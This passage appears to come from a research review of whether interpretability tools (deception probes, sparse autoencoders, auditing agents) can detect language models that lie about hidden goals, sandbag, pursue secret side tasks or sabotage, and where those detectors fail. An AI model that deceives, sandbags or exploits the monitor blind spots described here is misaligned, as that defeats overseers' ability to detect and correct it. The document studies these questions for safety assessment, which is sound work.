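One test uses two model organisms that both deny having a goal of steering certain customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. The first is lying, while the second really doesn't have the goal. The researchers removed the chain of thought so that the transcripts had the same structure, and a monitor that saw only the text would have no basis for telling them apart. The axial probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At its chosen threshold, it had a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 3%.

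Bird Labs was also the easiest case. In a wider test on eight organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. The axial probe's median AUROC was 90.8%, with a low of 63% on a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. At a false positive rate of about 2%, the probe caught 94% of the Bird Labs lies but a median of 40% across the eight organisms.

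On hidden goals, a much simpler method did about as well as the probes. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial after the follow-up question. Its median AUROC was 91.3% and its median recall was 39%. The method needs only grey-box access, because it uses the model's output probabilities and not its activations.

The researchers doubt that the mathematics model believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on the mathematics model. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. The rise supports their explanation, but the example also changes the test, because it puts visible evidence of the behaviour in the conversation. Researchers who attribute a miss to missing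 belief need independent evidence about whether the model held that belief, because otherwise no miss could count against the detector.

The Bird Labs model pursues its hidden goal only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested the model only with free-tier prompts would probably miss the goal.

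The probes did better on Chinese-developed models' answers to politically sensitive questions. A judge model from outside China labelled these answers. On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial and MLPEnsemble probes caught 86–100% of the deceptive answers with at most 4% false positives. The researchers had set the thresholds on FIBS data, so both the probes and their thresholds generalised to behaviour that nobody had trained into the models for the experiment.

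In SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent pursues a secret side task alongside its assigned work, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%. The best text monitor, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7%.

These are good results from a small part of each network, but they come from favourable conditions. Most of the training data is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning text, although modern agents produce a lot of it. The follow-up question also describes the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. In SHADE-Arena, the question was "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" In BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, less specific questions caused false positives in long episodes, so the researchers asked directly about a hidden side task. The hidden-goal test likewise asked each model about a specific goal, so an evaluator would need to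 suspect that goal first.

### Why the same models gave worse results before

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who had reached a much less favourable conclusion in June 2026. They trained 13 organisms by giving each of seven kinds of hidden behaviour to one or both of two Qwen models. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the model's responses under that prompt, and fine-tuned the model to respond the same way without the prompt. One organism treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

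To check that the denials were lies, the researchers kept only responses in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some model organisms on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

The detectors included the Apollo probe, which follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and a new Did-You-Lie probe, trained on the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?". A third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of the answers. All three worked well when a prompt told the model to lie, and much worse on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest cases the detector doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

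| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The Apollo probe still scored lies above honest answers 75% of the time (its AUROC), but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary assistant responses would exceed it. If the false positive rate stayed near 1% on the organisms, the probe's balanced accuracy of 52% implies a recall of about 5%.

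The failures had different causes. When the researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the Apollo probe still performed at chance, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie in general. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85% on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained models. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained organisms, at 82%, but the test favoured it because the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, since they can't prove that a model is lying without some way of detecting the lie. Their tests therefore leave out lies that no available method can detect.

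Hollinsworth and colleagues later compared their axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared behaviours, using similar honest controls. The median AUROC was 94% for the axial probe and 75% for the Did-You-Lie probe. Simpler single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 74–86%, depending on the layer. The axial design accounts for about 9 points of the 19-point gap when measured against the best of these. The rest may come from the training data, the questions or the choice of base models, whose effects the researchers did not separate. The axial probe also had the advantage of using activations recorded with the chain of thought in place, which in these examples states the hidden goal.

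The two papers' results are closer than they look, because the papers use different measures. In the wider test without the chain of thought, a median recall of 40% at a 2% false positive rate corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 69%, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 65%. The comparison is rough, because the questions and controls differ and Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds using each organism's own honest answers. It still suggests that the newer probes rank lies much better, but that a strict limit on false alarms leaves many lies undetected.

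### Finding a hidden behaviour nobody has named

An auditor often doesn't know which question to ask. Marks and colleagues studied this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide this objective. Four human teams who did not know the objective looked for it, and three found it. Hubinger's objection that auditing games test tools rather than understanding applies to this study.

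Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The investigator had all three kinds of tool at once, so these figures do not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

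Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested the tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was correct.

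With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. In this tool, a second model wrote many opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text instead of in the chat format. Two similar tools also scored above 50%.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models trained more robustly not to confess. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

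White-box tools helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, while two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. In another case, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming on a model that cheats on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't recognise its importance. A more capable investigator might get more from the same output.

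These results are compatible with those from FIBS, because the tasks and tools were different. AuditBench did not test deception probes. Its sparse autoencoder and activation oracle used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may barely reflect a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The FIBS probes were used to judge a denial of a goal that the researchers had already named. A probe could therefore be useful for checking a suspicion even if white-box tools are of little help in forming one.

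Researchers disagree about whether AuditBench's models are aware of their trained behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues take it as evidence of awareness that the models readily confessed before they were trained not to. But Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of the same behaviours on 17.5–20% of questions, so a confession from this model is weak evidence. This uncertainty matters more for lie detection than for auditing, because an auditor only has to find a harmful behaviour, whether or not the model is aware of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour develops more diffusely during ordinary training.

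## Whether the signals capture every concerning pattern of reasoning

Tests with known answers measure recall only on the kinds of lie researchers thought to include. Question 1c is about all of a model's concerning cognition, including kinds that appear in no test. Coverage is recall over that whole set, and it can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how many cases the set contains.

Suppose that a share *u* of a model's concerning cases belong to kinds that nobody has tested. If a detector catches a share *r* of the tested kinds and a share *s* of the others, then

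coverage = (1 − *u*) *r* + *u* *s*

With invented values of *r* = 94%, *u* = 30% and *s* = 10%, coverage is about 69%. Better experiments can measure *r* precisely, but they give little information about *u* or *s*.

A signal can therefore be reliable for lies about hidden goals without showing that the model has no mechanism for deceiving people. Sharkey and colleagues discuss enumerative safety as an approach to this stronger claim. An evaluator would break the network into all its components and check that none relates to, say, bioweapons. Basic descriptions might be enough, because the evaluator would need to know only what each component is about. But the list has to be complete, so the evaluator loses the advantage of reading only part of the network.

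### A safety case that relies on features

A sketch by Roger Grosse, which Anthropic published in 2024, shows where coverage enters an argument for deploying a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Grosse imagines a developer who can't rule out that a model is capable of sabotage, such as planting vulnerabilities in code or hiding its abilities during tests. The developer argues that the model could not do this without activating features that staff are watching:

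1. The developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer and lists human concepts relevant to sabotage, including deception, secret agendas and malign plans.
2. A weaker model labels the features. The developer selects those that match the concepts, and adds features that become active when prompts or steering make the model misbehave.
3. Features of high concern end the session when they activate, and staff study the transcript if they have permission to read it.
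4. The developer tests the features on three model organisms chosen to represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. Some of the features must activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations. Switching them off must also prevent the misbehaviour.

The argument requires that any reasoning frequent enough to cause a bad outcome will very probably activate something on the list, though features need not be the true units of the model's reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues consider such approaches promising but find it difficult to validate that learned features capture all concerning reasoning. Success on three organisms does not show that the list would work on a fourth, and Grosse acknowledges that real misalignment may arise through other mechanisms. He also points out that a feature may be harmful only in combination with others, in which case a list of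 individually alarming features would be the wrong thing to check.

Grosse argues separately that an autoencoder trained on enough data should not miss the relevant features. The developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many occurrences an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If a backdoor took 1,000 examples and a feature took 100 occurrences, an autoencoder trained on comfortably more than a tenth of the data should learn the backdoor's features. Grosse expects misalignment that arises naturally to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the same autoencoder should learn its features too. This last step seems the weakest, because a model might generalise to bad behaviour from many unrelated examples, without any one pattern recurring often enough for the autoencoder to learn it. Grosse calls missing features hard to deal with, and thinks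 that none of his sketches fully succeeds against sabotage.

### When a detector finds nothing

Casper and colleagues give a smaller example of treating a missing signal as reassurance. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor with black-box access can only collect answers and look for pandering, but one with access to activations could train a classifier to tell whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. They argue that if no classifier could do this, there would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

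A user's message can affect the answer only through the activations, so if the activations have the same distribution for conservative and liberal users, the answers must too. But an auditor observes only that a particular classifier failed to tell the two groups apart on activations from the prompts tested, which doesn't establish that the distributions are the same.

A classifier can fail even when the model's activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on deceptive role-play in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUROC was 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on sandbagging reached 86.9% on the same layer's activations. An auditor with only the role-play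 probe might have concluded that the activations contained little information about whether the model was sandbagging.

The choice of layer and token matters too. In a language model, later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones at every layer. A probe on the last token, halfway through the network, may miss the user's politics because the model has yet to retrieve that information from an earlier sentence. A classifier that reads every token at the first layer will detect the user's politics whatever the model does with them, because the words "I'm a conservative" are in the prompt. To infer from a probe's failure that the model isn't using the user's politics, the auditor would have to read a point that all the relevant information must pass through, such as the final layer's activation just before each token of the answer.

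The conclusion also applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. If every test user names a political party, the result doesn't cover users who only mention their church or trade union.

A capable model will almost certainly represent something as obvious as a user's stated politics, so the classifier will usually succeed, which shows only that the model could pander. Similarly, any model that can write a crime story has to represent deception somehow. An evaluator therefore can't expect to find the concept absent, and has to argue about when it is active and what the model does with it.

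### Missing features and misleading labels

In a 2024 study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and tested how completely the features covered the model's concepts. To look for a concept, they ran the model on a phrase that named it and took the five most active features at the final token. The model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder.

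Larger dictionaries had features for more concepts, and common concepts were much more likely to have a feature than rare ones. Chemical elements that appear often in the training data almost always had one. This may be because adding a feature reduces the autoencoder's average loss in proportion to how often the feature is active. A feature active on one token in a million reduces the loss a thousandth as much as an equally strong feature active on one in a thousand, so it tends to be left out when the dictionary's size is limited.

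An autoencoder's dictionary will probably include features for stories about deceit, since such stories are common. But its training text may contain very few cases of the model itself planning against its developers, so the dictionary may lack features for that planning. Researchers can add such cases to the training text, but only for kinds of planning they already know how to produce.

Natural language autoencoders don't use a fixed dictionary, but their reconstructions are also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues list the contents of sparse dictionaries' reconstruction errors as an open question. A rare concept may account for almost none of the variance, so even a very accurate reconstruction could leave it out.

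Even if the right feature exists, its label may mislead the evaluator. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the Claude 3 Sonnet study, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most. For instance, most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature are unrelated to the bridge.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for the opposite error, where a feature stays inactive although its label fits. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The model reads a transcript of earlier rounds and learns that it is the secret leader, and the other players then demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies,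 and only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop the model from lying, although adjusting a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

These labels may fit stories about deception without identifying the model's own lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran between two and 30 trials per model. A lie told in a game that invites lying may also not be the kind of deception that worries an evaluator. They also report that unlabelled features separated responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. But the most useful of these features concerned securities regulation and trade execution, so they may have tracked the subject matter rather than dishonesty.

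Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with features they selected by hand. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces the output of part of a layer from that part's input, which lets researchers trace how one feature influences another. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a secret word to keep hidden, then asked for it. They traced connections from words such as "private" and "confidential" to the answer and kept 112 features that could change whether the model revealed the word.

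Steering the ten most common of these features downwards made the model reveal the word in every case where it had concealed it. Steering them upwards made the model conceal the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had concealed it. The downward steering was also stronger than switching the features off, since the paper's formula sets each feature to minus four times its original strength.

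In this experiment, "deception" means keeping a secret when instructed to, which many people would call discretion. The researchers also selected the features by hand for their effect on such prompts, and they acknowledge that this selection may be biased. Still, the two most influential features were about secrecy and obscuring information, and the only reliable feature in the party game was also about secrecy. An evaluator who searched for the word "deception" could have missed these features.

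### Probes and unfamiliar kinds of deception

Probes depend on their training examples rather than on automatic labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied this dependence in Gemma 2 9B, using the same type of probe as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which learns from the same factual statements placed after an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The researchers wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truth, along with control pairs and alternative wordings. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens together explained about 6%.

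The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten test sets from 68.9% to 72.1%. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each test set raised it to 79.7%, with large differences between the sets.

| Test set | AUROC, default prompts | AUROC, best-matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 68.9% | 79.7% |
| Lies told under pressure about known facts (MASK) | 37.4% | 69.7% |
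| Sandbagging | 51.8% | 65.7% |
| Persuading someone of a falsehood in a game | 98.4% | 98.5% |

On the MASK facts, the default probe scored honest answers above lies more often than not. Testing it only on the persuasion game would not have revealed this. The figures for the matched probes are optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its test set results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a matched probe often beats the default one when the evaluator knows the kind of deception in advance.

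Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which threats matter to them and choose probes that match. This is sensible for improving recall on a known threat, but it doesn't help detect a kind of deception that nobody has named. Running all the probes at once would widen coverage, but their false alarms would add up, as they do when an evaluator watches many features. Keeping the combined false positive rate of 16 independent probes at 1% would require limiting each to about 0.06%, which would lower recall on every kind of deception.

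A better probe might instead rely on what different kinds of deception have in common. Yoo and Skapars looked for this in the principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. When they used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 components, a probe trained on role-play improved from 60.6% to 83.2%. The same approach raised the AUROC on false reports about insider trading from 70.6% to 92.9%. So the role-play data contained directions that transferred well, but the original probe relied on others.

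An evaluator facing an unknown threat has no labelled examples for finding those directions. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component and judge how widely it would generalise. Selecting components this way raised the insider-trading figure to 88.1% but the sandbagging figure only to 66.2%. The gain was smallest on the target least like the training data, where an evaluator worried about coverage most needs it. The broad training data used for the FIBS probes may help more, though those probes also did poorly on one model organism.

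A model can also learn during training to misbehave without producing the signal that evaluators rely on, so Grosse's safety case keeps the monitored features out of training.

### Estimating the cases that detectors miss

Evaluators can plant concerning cases and count how many the detectors catch. Suppose they plant 50 and the detectors catch all of them. If the true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all 50 is (1 − *m*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

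This bound, like the earlier one from random prompts, applies only to cases similar to those in the sample. Fifty transcripts from one model organism may reveal a lot about that organism and very little about another, so to measure coverage, an evaluator should count organisms as well as transcripts. Three organisms, as in Grosse's sketch, would give an upper bound of about 63% even if all three passed and had been drawn at random from every possible form of misalignment, which nobody knows how to do.

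Grosse's final check makes the planted cases harder through a game in which a red team builds a misaligned model and tries to get it past the developer's whole procedure. The red team knows the procedure but not the specific features, and must explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training. A detector that catches these models deserves more confidence than one tested only on convenient examples. But such models are hard to make, so the red team may produce only a few kinds, and Grosse worries that repeated rounds would fit the defence to those. It is also unclear how to interpret a game in which the red team wins once, the developer fixes the problem, and the red team loses every later round.

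Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many cases detectors miss without any planted cases. Suppose one detector finds 40 confirmed cases in a set of transcripts, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's cases, so if the two work independently, its recall is about 50%, and its 30 cases are about half of a total of 60. Together the detectors found 50 different cases, which leaves an estimated ten unseen.

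Treating the two detectors as independent is a strong assumption. If the transcripts contained another 40 cases that neither detector could register, the counts would be the same, but the true total would be 100, with 50 unseen. Two probes trained on similar lies, or two dictionaries trained on the same text, could easily share such blind spots. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of deception cause the opposite error, because their lists overlap little and the estimated total comes out too high. A probe and a person investigating users' complaints would make a better pair than two probes, although both could still miss a deception that causes no visible harm and resembles nothing in the probe's training data.

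### Choosing uses that do not need completeness

Given such difficulties, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but "weak at being complete or precise", and it chooses its projects accordingly. For example, if a model inserts a security vulnerability into monitoring code, researchers can gather evidence for and against the explanations that it was scheming or confused. The team describes this as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". It also recommends using probes, which take little compute, as first-line monitors and investigating what they flag with slower methods.

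The evidence on missing features and poor transfer supports this choice. A detector with 40% recall can still expose a real case of sabotage, and the cases it misses don't make that discovery less serious. But it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe. The DeepMind team's approach also needs an incident to investigate, and the team notes that a model that schemes while evading detection may leave no conclusive evidence.

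It also doesn't provide the worst-case guarantee Hubinger demands. A developer who releases a model that might be capable of causing a catastrophe has to argue that it won't, even if they choose more tractable interpretability projects. Other safeguards can support part of that argument. In another of Grosse's sketches, the developer accepts that the model may be malign, restricts where people can use it, and argues that monitoring would catch any attempt at serious harm. The developer then has to cover harmful actions instead of thoughts, and actions are easier to list and to stage in tests. Grosse still thinks it is very hard to give rigorous guarantees from observed outputs alone.

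Anthropic has since attempted a real assessment of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that autonomous misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to the summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. As with a list of features, the conclusion could be wrong if the list of pathways omits an important one.
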